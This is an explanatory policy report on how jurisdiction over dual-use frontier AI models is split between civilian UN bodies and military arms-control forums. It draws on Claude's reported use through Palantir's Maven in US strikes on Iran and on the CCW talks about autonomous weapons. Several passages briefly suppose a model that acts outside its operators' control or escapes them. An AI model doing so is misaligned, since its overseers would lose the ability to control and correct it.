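# Dividing Jurisdiction Between a Civilian Frontier AI Agency and Military AI Arms-Control Forums

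## What is being divided, and between which bodies

Governments discuss artificial intelligence in two separate sets of international meetings. In one, arms-control diplomats deal with autonomous weapons and, since about 2023, other military uses of AI. In the other, different officials, scientists and companies deal with civilian AI. Some researchers have proposed an international agency for civilian AI that would set standards for the most capable models and perhaps check that developers follow them. This division works only if someone can tell a civilian model from a military one. Companies now sell models that are both, so someone has to decide which forum has jurisdiction over them (here, authority over a subject rather than a court's authority over persons or territory).

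Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, shows the difficulty. Anyone can buy access to it, and the same model that people use for marketing emails and dinner recipes also served in the US attack on Iran (Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The Pentagon formed a partnership with Anthropic in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). Two days before the strikes began on 28 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the model's military uses (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Officers probably reached Claude through software from the data firm Palantir (The Soufan Center, 2026). Palantir's Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield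 and proposes targets.

Accounts differ on how directly Claude was involved in choosing targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, described a merged system that can produce ranked target lists within minutes. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) described Claude as an add-on that helps staff work with Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets.

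No international body has a mandate that covers all three of these questions: how Anthropic tested Claude, whether those tests had any bearing on planning air strikes, and what the model contributed to a particular strike. The public dispute over Claude's military use went through contracts and American courts instead. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the defence department insisted on "any lawful use" and declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. A California court struck down one designation in August 2026 and a Washington appeals court upheld the other in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). OpenAI, one of the firms that replaced Anthropic, also sets its limits by contract, including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons,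 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The model and the stages of its life

Developers train general-purpose models, such as Claude, on broad data, and users can apply them to many civilian or military tasks with little or no change. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also ties the term to the capabilities of today's most advanced models. As the most advanced models improve, an older model can drop out of the category while an army still relies on it.

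Six stages matter for jurisdiction, mostly because the model, or the knowledge of what it is doing, changes hands along the way.

| Stage | What happens | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer builds the model from very large amounts of data | The developer |
| Evaluation | Testers measure what the model can do, dangerous tasks included | The developer and any outside testers it admits |
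| Release | The developer sells access, or publishes the model for anyone to copy | The developer, and to some extent the public |
| Adaptation | The developer, a contractor or the customer tunes the model for particular work or connects it to other software | Whoever does the adapting |
| Deployment | Users put the model to work | The user and the operator of the surrounding system |
| Incident | Someone misuses the model, it fails, or it acts outside its operators' control | The user, often on a classified network if the user is military |

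Other divisions are coarser. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, sorts safeguards into training, deployment and monitoring after deployment. Adaptation has a separate row here because a model can change a good deal at that stage. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, on the following year's edition, reported that developers increasingly improve models by refining them for specific tasks after the main training. Anthropic has built custom models for national security customers, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described military-tuned versions of other firms' models. A test result from the day of public release may therefore be a poor guide to the version a general staff is using. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, noted that the 2026 report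 recommends incident reporting. This raises a different problem, because someone must have the standing to receive the reports.

Many goods, such as precision machine tools, are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both civilian and military purposes. A machine tool stands in one building, its maker knows how many it has shipped, and an inspector can see what it is cutting. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that is easy to copy. The civilian and military copies can be identical, and often only what the user types makes a use military. Even the safety tests are dual-use, since a government can use the results of a test of how well a model finds software flaws to judge how useful the model would be for breaking into software.

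Models are also easy to swap. Vincent reported that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and Maven had switched months earlier. By then, an international ruling on Claude alone would not have affected Maven.

### What a body can do, and how to split the work

"Oversight" covers several different jobs. Scientific assessment establishes what models can do and how dangerous they are, but does not prescribe a response. Standard-setting specifies how developers or users should behave. Monitoring routinely checks whether they comply. Investigation examines a particular event to find out what happened and who was responsible. Enforcement penalises those who break the rules, for instance by revoking a licence or cutting off access to computer chips.

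In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give a longer list of eight functions, including safety research, building agreement on risks, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips and data. The list has no separate entry for investigation. That is understandable in a paper about starting an institution, but a strike on the wrong building or a model that escapes its operators needs to be investigated.

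Drafters can divide jurisdiction along at least four lines, and the Maven case comes out differently under each.

- By function, a civilian scientific body could assess every frontier model, Claude included, while a military forum alone looked into its use in war.
- By stage, a civilian agency might answer for Claude up to its release and a military forum from the moment someone adapts it for Maven. The second forum would then depend on test records that the first one holds.
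- By user, Claude in a hospital and Claude at US Central Command would belong to different forums on the same afternoon, even if both ran the same version. Contractors and intelligence agencies would be hard to place.
- By item, a forum takes charge of a defined thing, whoever uses it. If the item is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, Claude in Maven falls outside, because US policy still requires humans to select every target, according to Defense One.

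If jurisdiction is divided by item, much depends on how each item is defined, and governments know this. Bruun and colleagues describe long arguments over whether an autonomous weapon must "identify" targets as well as select and engage them, and they attribute these arguments to states' interest in how much the talks should cover.

### Two families of forum

The military forums grew out of arms control. Their oldest discussion of AI concerns lethal autonomous weapons and has run for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The UN General Assembly has also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023 and on military AI more broadly since 2024. Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, and the United States led a political declaration. These bodies hold discussions and sometimes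 adopt texts, but none of them conducts inspections.

The civilian bodies are newer and more scattered. They include a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and two bodies the UN created in 2025, a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The mandates of both UN bodies cover only non-military AI, and Bruun and colleagues describe a "clear separation" within the UN between civilian and military AI. No international civilian agency with powers over frontier models exists yet. Ho and colleagues sketched one that would set standards and possibly monitor compliance, and compared it with the international bodies for civil aviation and nuclear energy. The jurisdiction question is therefore partly about the wording of existing mandates and partly about the design of a future agency, which governments could still change.

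### Consensus, majority and binding force

How much a forum's jurisdiction matters depends on how the forum makes decisions and whether its agreements are legally binding. Under consensus, a single state can block a proposal by objecting, while under majority voting a proposal can pass despite objections. A treaty, or a protocol attached to one, binds the states that join it. A political commitment records what governments intend to do but does not legally bind them.

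The CCW works by consensus among 128 parties. At its review conference in November 2026, around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed to take two years to "elaborate" an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, saying that a binding outcome was still possible.

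The General Assembly votes. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 to 6, with Russia and the United States among the six. But Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. So the body that can outvote a great power cannot bind it, and the body that could produce a binding protocol needs that power's consent before it can even begin. (The UN Security Council can bind every member state, but each of its five permanent members has a veto.)

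Even when states agree to set up a body, some may not take part. The Assembly approved the terms of the Global Dialogue without a vote, but the United States, where several of the leading AI developers are based, then rejected the initiative and did not attend its launch.

### The rules of war apply in any forum

International humanitarian law, the rules on how parties may fight, binds states whatever technology they use, so it covers military AI even where a mandate is missing. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the four rules that matter most here.

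Distinction requires parties to a conflict to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. Weapons review requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

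The strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed more than 170 people on the first day of the Iran campaign, shows how these rules apply when an AI system is involved. The building had once belonged to a military base. According to Defense One, it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Klare noted that US officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed human error. The legal question is mainly whether the planners took feasible precautions to verify the target. That duty falls on them however quickly their software produced the target list.

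Weapons review fits less well. It is debatable whether a language model that arranges information for planners counts as a "means or method of warfare". The United States has never ratified the protocol, although its defence department reviews weapons under its own rules. Each state conducts its own reviews and has no duty to show the results to any forum. The Soufan Center raised weak enforcement of humanitarian law as a concern in this campaign.

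### Gaps, overlaps and conflicts

A gap exists where no forum may act. It makes sense to look for gaps one function at a time, because diplomats may be free to discuss a subject that nobody may investigate. The use of Claude in Maven is roughly such a case. The UN's scientific panel may not examine it because it is military, and the CCW talks concern weapons that need no further human intervention. States could raise it in the three days of informal exchanges on military AI that the General Assembly scheduled for June 2026, but the mandate for those exchanges was to share views, with no power to demand records from a developer or an army.

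Forums overlap when more than one may act on the same thing. Autonomous weapons, for example, already come up in both the CCW and the General Assembly. Some governments worry that initiatives outside the UN risk fragmenting the effort, according to Bruun and colleagues' summary of the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI. Yet overlap also gives states a way round a blocked forum. They banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions through treaties negotiated outside the UN, and they could do the same for autonomous weapons.

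Two forums conflict when someone cannot obey both. No such international conflict has yet arisen over a frontier model, but the Washington appeals court's ruling on Anthropic suggests what one might look like. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court counted it against Anthropic that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. A civilian safety agency might well require developers to monitor their models after release and correct faults, which takes the kind of access that a defence ministry could treat as a security risk.

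## How UN resolutions separate civilian from military AI

The UN General Assembly separated civilian from military AI mostly through two sentences written eight months apart. Both are scope clauses, which state what a resolution covers, and each excludes roughly what the other includes.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which covers "the whole life cycle of artificial intelligence capabilities applied in the military domain". The resolution lists eleven stages, from pre-design through development, evaluation, sale and use to decommissioning, and excludes civilian AI. In August 2025, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It limits the work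 of both to the "non-military domain", excluding AI "for military purposes".

Resolution 79/239 also separated lethal autonomous weapons from other military AI. States asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect governments' views with a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", because those weapons already had their own talks. He published the result, report A/80/78, in June 2025. The Assembly thus ended up with three categories: civilian AI, lethal autonomous weapons, and other military AI.

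| Compartment | Where states defined it | What it takes in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI | Resolution 79/325 | The Panel's yearly scientific assessment and the annual Dialogue | AI for military purposes |
| Military AI other than autonomous weapons | Resolution 79/239 and report A/80/78 | Military AI from pre-design to decommissioning | Civilian AI; the report also puts its focus away from autonomous weapons |
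| Lethal autonomous weapons | Separate Assembly resolutions and the CCW mandate | Weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention | Software that only informs a human decision |

The boundary around autonomous weapons is fairly soft. Guterres could still mention them despite the "focus" on other areas, and according to Bruun and colleagues he listed the autonomous weapons talks among the relevant UN processes. Governments also named autonomy in the use of force as one of 11 priorities for future dialogue. The exclusion of civilian AI from Resolution 79/239 is firmer, but it applies only to that resolution, and sponsors of a later resolution could drop it. Resolution 79/325 goes further than either because it restricts what two standing bodies may do year after year.

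Guterres received 49 submissions for his report A/80/78, 31 of them from member states. A similar exercise on autonomous weapons in 2024 drew submissions from 73 states, and Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that governments have more developed positions on those weapons. States described military uses well beyond weapons, including logistics, training, cyber defence and peacekeeping. A freight company and an army's supply corps could give the same model much the same logistics problem, but only the army's use would count as military.

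### Where a general-purpose model falls

If a company trains a model for general sale and an army buys access to it a year later, the two scope clauses apply different tests to the model.

Resolution 79/239 covers AI capabilities applied in the military domain, across their whole life cycle. If an army buys a company's model, a literal reading brings the company's earlier design, training and evaluation work under the resolution, even if nobody at the company had an army in mind. The test in 79/325 is closer to purpose. A model trained for any paying customer is not obviously "for military purposes", so the Panel can assess its training and test results even though an army is now among the customers. On these readings, the training falls under both resolutions, while the army's use of the model falls under 79/239 alone. If the army then builds the model into a weapon that selects and engages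 targets, that use belongs to the autonomous weapons talks, so the same model can fall under both resolutions and the talks at once.

Delegates could also read the mandates more narrowly. A delegate to a military meeting could argue that the training took place in a civilian company and that 79/239 does not cover the civilian domain. A delegate to the Dialogue could argue that a model with a military customer has become AI for military purposes. The second argument would exclude several leading models from the Panel's scope. The drafters seem unlikely to have intended this, since they gave the Dialogue the topics of safe and trustworthy AI systems and of open models, which any army can download. Still, if delegates on each side read their own mandate narrowly, neither forum will discuss the training of dual-use models.

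Neither resolution defines "military domain", so it is hard to tell whether the term covers police forces, border guards and intelligence agencies. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* groups "military and security applications" together and includes counter-terrorism and border security among them, although civilians do that work in many countries.

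Neither resolution sets up a procedure for doubtful cases, so in practice whoever writes the agenda decides. The Dialogue's two co-chairs identify its main topics, and the Panel can form whatever working groups it needs. They may have a little discretion, because the military exclusion is in the preamble of 79/325, and preambles usually guide how a resolution is interpreted rather than give instructions. The operative paragraph that gives the Panel its task refers to the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI and doesn't mention the military. But the Panel's members have reason to be careful, because the Assembly appoints them for three years and can end the Panel's mandate.

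### How the exclusion hardened

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on resolution 79/325, and the exclusion of military AI grew stricter from draft to draft. In the second draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states decided to create the two bodies. The draft did not restrict the bodies themselves to that domain.

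In the third draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the negotiators moved the limit to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. This wording did not mention the future work of the Panel and the Dialogue. In the fourth draft, the negotiators replaced "focuses on" with "limited to" and extended the limit to the activities of both bodies. The Assembly adopted that version almost word for word.

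The change also made the text vaguer. Under the third draft, one could have argued that "development for military purposes" meant training a model for an army, and that the Panel was free to study ordinary commercial training. Under the final wording, the two bodies' activities "do not refer to" military AI. Read literally, this might stop the Panel from mentioning that a model it has assessed also has military users.

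The drafts do not show which governments asked for the stricter wording. Over the same rounds, negotiators also scaled down the Dialogue's planned outcome, from an Assembly resolution on AI governance in the third draft to a negotiated declaration in the fourth and only consultations on "common understandings" in the final text. Governments that wanted the new bodies to stay small may have favored both changes, but this is a guess, and other governments may have wanted the exclusion to protect their armed forces from scrutiny.

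### Which committee handles what

The General Assembly does much of its work through Main Committees, in which every member state has a seat. After a committee approves a draft resolution, the full Assembly votes on it. The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, and the Second with economic and financial matters. The Second Committee's 2026 programme of work also includes information technology for sustainable development.

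UNODA notes that the General Assembly had passed several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI before it first took up military AI in 2024. Resolution 79/239 came through the First Committee, and states placed military AI on the agenda under "General and complete disarmament". Resolution 79/325 went to the plenary without passing through a Main Committee, under an item on strengthening the UN system. A follow-up draft that Russia proposed in 2026 went to the Second Committee.

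Diplomats may discuss the same AI model as a disarmament issue in one committee and as a development issue in another. Both committees report to the same plenary, which could in principle combine the two subjects. But sponsors have usually settled a text's scope before it reaches the plenary, which mostly has to accept or reject it.

### The military track and the United States

The First Committee approved the draft of resolution 79/239 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it. A year later, its sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, introduced a successor, resolution 80/58, which the full General Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First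 Committee* lists Burundi, Israel and the United States as the new opponents.

Support had therefore held up, but the United States, home to many of the leading developers, had changed sides. Its delegation said the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution required only the informal exchanges of June 2026 and a factual summary of them, which UNODA was to send to the First Committee. Academics, civil society and companies could take part alongside governments. A developer could thus attend both these exchanges and the Global Dialogue, and answer questions about the same model in each.

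The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants heard from experts about Maven and about software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Many participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgment, and that AI errors would kill civilians. They considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia rejected any binding measure. Participants reached no consensus on measures, but they largely agreed that further talks would be useful. South Korea's ambassador suggested that states use the following months to think about next steps for the Assembly.

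That is a small result, although the mandate required little more. It did show that governments can discuss a particular system in a UN meeting on military AI even when that system contains a commercial model. The United States did not attend, so it could not explain how it had used Maven in Iran.

By October the First Committee was debating military AI again. Pakistan's delegation pointed out that armies already use AI to identify targets, and the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The United States considered the UN the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain". Supporters of international rules were already looking ahead to the next REAIM summit, in Nairobi in April 2027.

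### AI in nuclear command and control

On the day it adopted 80/58, the Assembly also passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of those systems, including any that incorporate AI. The vote was much closer, at 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN's list of opponents includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). France and the United Kingdom had co-sponsored the general resolution on military AI.

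Unlike the broader resolutions, the nuclear resolution does not require anyone to classify an AI model as civilian or military. Its demand applies to the nuclear command system regardless of the AI inside, so it would cover commercial and purpose-built military models on the same terms. This approach works because the protected system is easy to identify. A similar rule would be harder to write for intelligence analysis or operational planning, where the surrounding system may be an ordinary computer used by an army officer. Most of the governments that would have to comply voted against even this narrow resolution.

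### The civilian track loses its consensus

No state had insisted on a vote on 79/325, but the Assembly did vote in February 2026 when it appointed the Panel's members. The result was 117 to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. The United States and Paraguay voted no. A US representative called the Panel a major overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

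States split differently in the next vote, on a Russian text supporting the Panel and the Dialogue that Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored. The Second Committee approved it on 24 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with Brazil, China and India in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Russian reports give 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, the same figure it reports for a trade resolution at that meeting, so one of its numbers may be a mistake. The plenary was due to take up the text in December.

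Among the opponents, the United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the sponsors were trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had discussed its substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* quotes Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, as saying that Western states opposed the draft because they disliked its passages on sharing technology and on preventing a few companies and countries from monopolising AI.

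None of the reported objections concerned the military exclusion, which the Russian draft repeats. States that agree on little else about the UN's role in AI seem content to leave military AI out of this part of it. The draft calls for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, and Resolution 79/239 already covers the whole life cycle of military AI. If the plenary adopts the Russian text, one Assembly resolution will cover civilian AI from design to retirement and another will do the same for military AI. A general-purpose model has only one design stage, so both resolutions would cover that stage.

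### The Security Council has no such exclusion

The United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea convened formal UN Security Council meetings on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025 respectively. The Council discusses AI as part of its general responsibility for international peace and security, so it considers whether AI might threaten peace, which a civilian model could do as well as a military one.

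The Council can discuss a wide range of AI issues. At its September 2025 meeting, members discussed the misuse of AI and the loss of human control over it, Bruun and colleagues report, and South Korea launched an expert commission's report on military AI there. The Global Dialogue's mandate would not have allowed it to receive that report. In November 2026, a Microsoft executive told the Council that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered security weakness into a working attack, according to EconoTimes. Either a criminal or an army could carry out such an attack, and the Council could hear about it without first establishing which.

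The Council has this freedom but little capacity for routine work. South Korea did not seek any decision from the 2025 meeting, and the Council has no standing technical staff for AI comparable to the Panel. Its permanent members also disagree about the basics. CNews reported that at the Council's meeting in September 2026, the US representative firmly opposed global governance of AI development, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. Either country can veto a resolution. Governments can therefore use the Council to raise a case that straddles the civilian and military tracks, but it is poorly suited to deciding every month which track a model belongs to.

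### Whether to keep the tracks apart

Supporters of separation can point first to resolution 79/325, in which the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote, while the resolutions on military AI have gone to recorded votes with Russia against. The negotiating record does not establish that excluding military AI made this agreement possible. At the August 2025 meeting that adopted 79/325, according to the UN's account, the United States cast the only vote against another resolution, on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States. It was evidently willing to be the only opponent, yet it let 79/325 pass. The exclusion may have reassured it, or it may have seen little harm in a panel with no power to prescribe anything.

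Russia's conduct is better evidence. It has opposed the Assembly's resolutions on military AI and rejected binding measures in Geneva, but it voted for the Panel's members and then sponsored a resolution that supported both civilian bodies and kept the military exclusion. A combined process would have given Russia a reason to resist all of it. The exclusion does not guarantee agreement, as the 79 to 57 vote shows, but it has probably kept one large opponent of military rules involved in the civilian work.

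There are also practical reasons for the separation. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, and its stated aims are to promote sustainable development and narrow digital divides between countries. An argument over air strikes could easily take up both days. Poorer countries already struggle to take part. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because there was no secured funding to help the least developed countries participate in the second Dialogue. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states chose Geneva for the military exchanges partly because diplomats there have spent a decade on autonomous weapons and can avoid repeating that work.

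Separation mainly weakens the evidence available to the military side. The civilian side has a standing scientific panel, whose members must disclose their conflicts of interest and report every year. The military side has no equivalent and relied in June 2026 on invited experts and the secretary-general's summary of submissions. Yet generals and civilian scientists want to know many of the same things about a commercial model, such as how often it invents facts or how it behaves when someone tries to mislead it. The Panel may study these questions for hospitals and banks, but the wording of resolution 79/325 does not allow it to explain what the answers mean for an army. Nobody on the military side has a mandate to use the Panel's findings for that purpose.

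In their submissions for A/80/78, many governments asked for military AI rules that cover the entire life cycle, including design and development, and that depend on how people use AI rather than on the technology itself. These requests are compatible for a purpose-built weapon. They are harder to reconcile for a commercial model, because the company that designs it may not know its eventual use and the army that uses it had no part in the design. Rules for the whole life cycle would have to cover the company, but resolution 79/239 excludes civilian AI.

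The case for negotiating civilian and military AI separately is stronger than the case for studying them separately. Separate negotiations allow Russia to refuse to discuss binding limits on targeting in one forum and still discuss development aid in another. They do not require a scientific panel to avoid all reference to the military uses of a model it has already studied. A clause closer to the third draft, which limited the resolution without mentioning the Panel's own activities, would have left more room for a factual assessment, though Russia or the United States might have refused it. States can revisit the wording at the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. They are due to review the Global Digital Compact at that session and may decide whether the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

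## What the autonomous weapons talks, REAIM and the US declaration cover

The General Assembly separated lethal autonomous weapons from other military AI and left them to talks that had been running in Geneva for years under a treaty. The REAIM summits and the US-led political declaration are not based on a treaty, and they cover much more. These forums are often described as governing uses of AI rather than models, which is mostly accurate for the Geneva talks but less so for REAIM and the declaration. Those two formally include the development of military AI in their scope, but they have no way to examine it.

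| Forum | Legal basis | Who takes part | How it decides | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group | A mandate from the parties to the 1980 convention | The 128 parties, with contributions from observer states, the Red Cross and civil society | Consensus | Draft an instrument and recommend it to the parties |
| General Assembly and its First Committee | The UN Charter | All UN member states | Majority vote | Recommend action and convene meetings |
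| REAIM | None; host governments convene the summits | States, companies, academics and civil society | Each state decides whether to endorse the text | Publish voluntary guidance |
| US Political Declaration | None; a US initiative of 2023 | States that endorse it | Each state decides whether to endorse it | Record what the endorsers intend to do |

### The expert group and its mandate

The CCW is a framework treaty whose separate protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A protocol on autonomous weapons would join the existing ones.

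The parties gave the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, a working group open to all of them. The CCW's *Final report* (2025) traces the group to a decision by the convention's 2016 Fifth Review Conference. For 2024 to 2026, the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In the Netherlands Permanent Representation's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a speaker at General Assembly consultations called the mandate a "carefully crafted formula". It allowed governments to work on the same draft whether or not they wanted a treaty.

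The group met for 30 days over the three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that delegates revised from round to round. They officially adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that afternoon, and they finished in the early hours of the 5th. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* described the result as non-binding.

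Türkiye put on record that the elements create no new legal obligations, and that "must" in them refers only to duties a state already has. The group could only make recommendations. It asked the November review conference to endorse the elements and to decide, again by consensus, how the work should continue.

### When a model becomes part of a weapon

Delegates agreed on a working characterization, which states can revise later, and avoided calling it a "definition". The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Delegates changed some of the wording by September but kept these main parts.

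A general-purpose model would count as one of the "technological components". If an army connected a commercial vision model to an armed drone, and the drone could then find and attack targets by itself, the model would be part of an autonomous weapon. The same model on a laptop would not be, even if it could identify tanks in photographs, because the combination has to include a weapon. The CCW therefore covers the drone and the copy of the model on board, but not the other copies.

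Many armed systems also fall outside the category of autonomous weapons. The pilot of a remotely operated drone, for example, may make every decision about targets. Anews notes that some autonomous weapons work without AI.

On the last day of the talks, the chair told delegates that the group had understood the paragraph to turn on what a system is capable of doing, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered tests based on what the system was designed to do, or on its primary function, but had not adopted them. In the debate earlier that week, Ireland had warned that a "designed to" test would open a loophole (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

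General-purpose models could have made that loophole large. Suppose an army arms a reconnaissance drone, loads a commercial model onto it and lets it hunt for vehicles. The army could have argued that nobody had designed either the drone or the model to choose targets, but that argument is irrelevant under a capability test.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can still depend on how people use it. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, describes a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. The US military calls the missile semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank for itself.

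The 2026 characterization has a similar exception. A system can fall outside the characterization if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair's example was a particular formation that those people have identified. The exception does not apply if they have named only a class of target, such as rocket launchers, and the weapon determines which objects belong to it.

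Several delegations found this too loose. Bangladesh and Panama preferred "group of specific targets", which would make it plainer that a human had chosen each one. Brazil wanted the text to refer to the time and circumstances of the attack. Ireland explained that these matter because the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon flies around and the further it goes. The chair kept his wording and relied on the explanation he had put on record. A government that prefers a wide exception could later give that explanation little weight.

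### "Lethal" and "identify"

The word "lethal" has been in the group's mandate from the start, and delegates disagreed about whether it limits the subject. South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence. Panama replied that the term has no basis in humanitarian law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property. New Zealand worried that the addition would make the characterization too narrow.

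The compromise was to keep "lethal" in the name and state separately that a system can still count as a lethal autonomous weapon if someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects. That matters for weapons such as the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area and dives on enemy radars. Without the extra sentence, a government might have claimed that the Harpy was not lethal because its intended target is a machine.

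The argument over "identify" is more technical but has more to do with AI models. Delegates removed the word in May 2025 and restored it in December, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). At the September session, they had discussed a revised version from the chair and then a further proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

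Under the wording "identify, select and engage", a system is covered only if it does all three without a human. An army could therefore leave a person formally responsible for one step, perhaps by having someone confirm an identification the software has already made, and say that the system falls outside the characterization. A characterization that used only "select and engage" would make this harder. So would replacing "and" with "or", which delegates also discussed.

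Law professor Aurel Sari, writing in the Lieber Institute article, thinks the list of verbs misdescribes how armies work. Under NATO procedures, political guidance sets the permitted kinds of target. Analysts then find candidates, check the intelligence and establish whether each is lawful. Commanders prioritize the approved targets, and just before the attack, someone confirms that the object in view is the right one.

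With the Harpy, people do part of the identification in advance by compiling a library of radar signatures and setting how closely a signal must match. The weapon then searches, compares and attacks. Asking whether the human or the machine "identified" the radar is not very useful, since both did some of it. Sari would go back to "select and engage" and treat identification as part of selection.

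Much of the military use of general-purpose models is in the earlier stages of that procedure, where analysts sift information and rank possible targets. If a person then selects the target, the software counts as decision support, which the CCW talks do not cover. Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warned that such systems might lead to many more civilian deaths and still escape attention because a human remains in charge.

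### Two tiers, and the human in between

The elements have a two-tier structure, in which states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. In the December 2025 draft, the first tier includes weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. As precautions for the second tier, the draft says states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and be able to switch the weapon off in time. They should also ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, "including through real-time machine learning".

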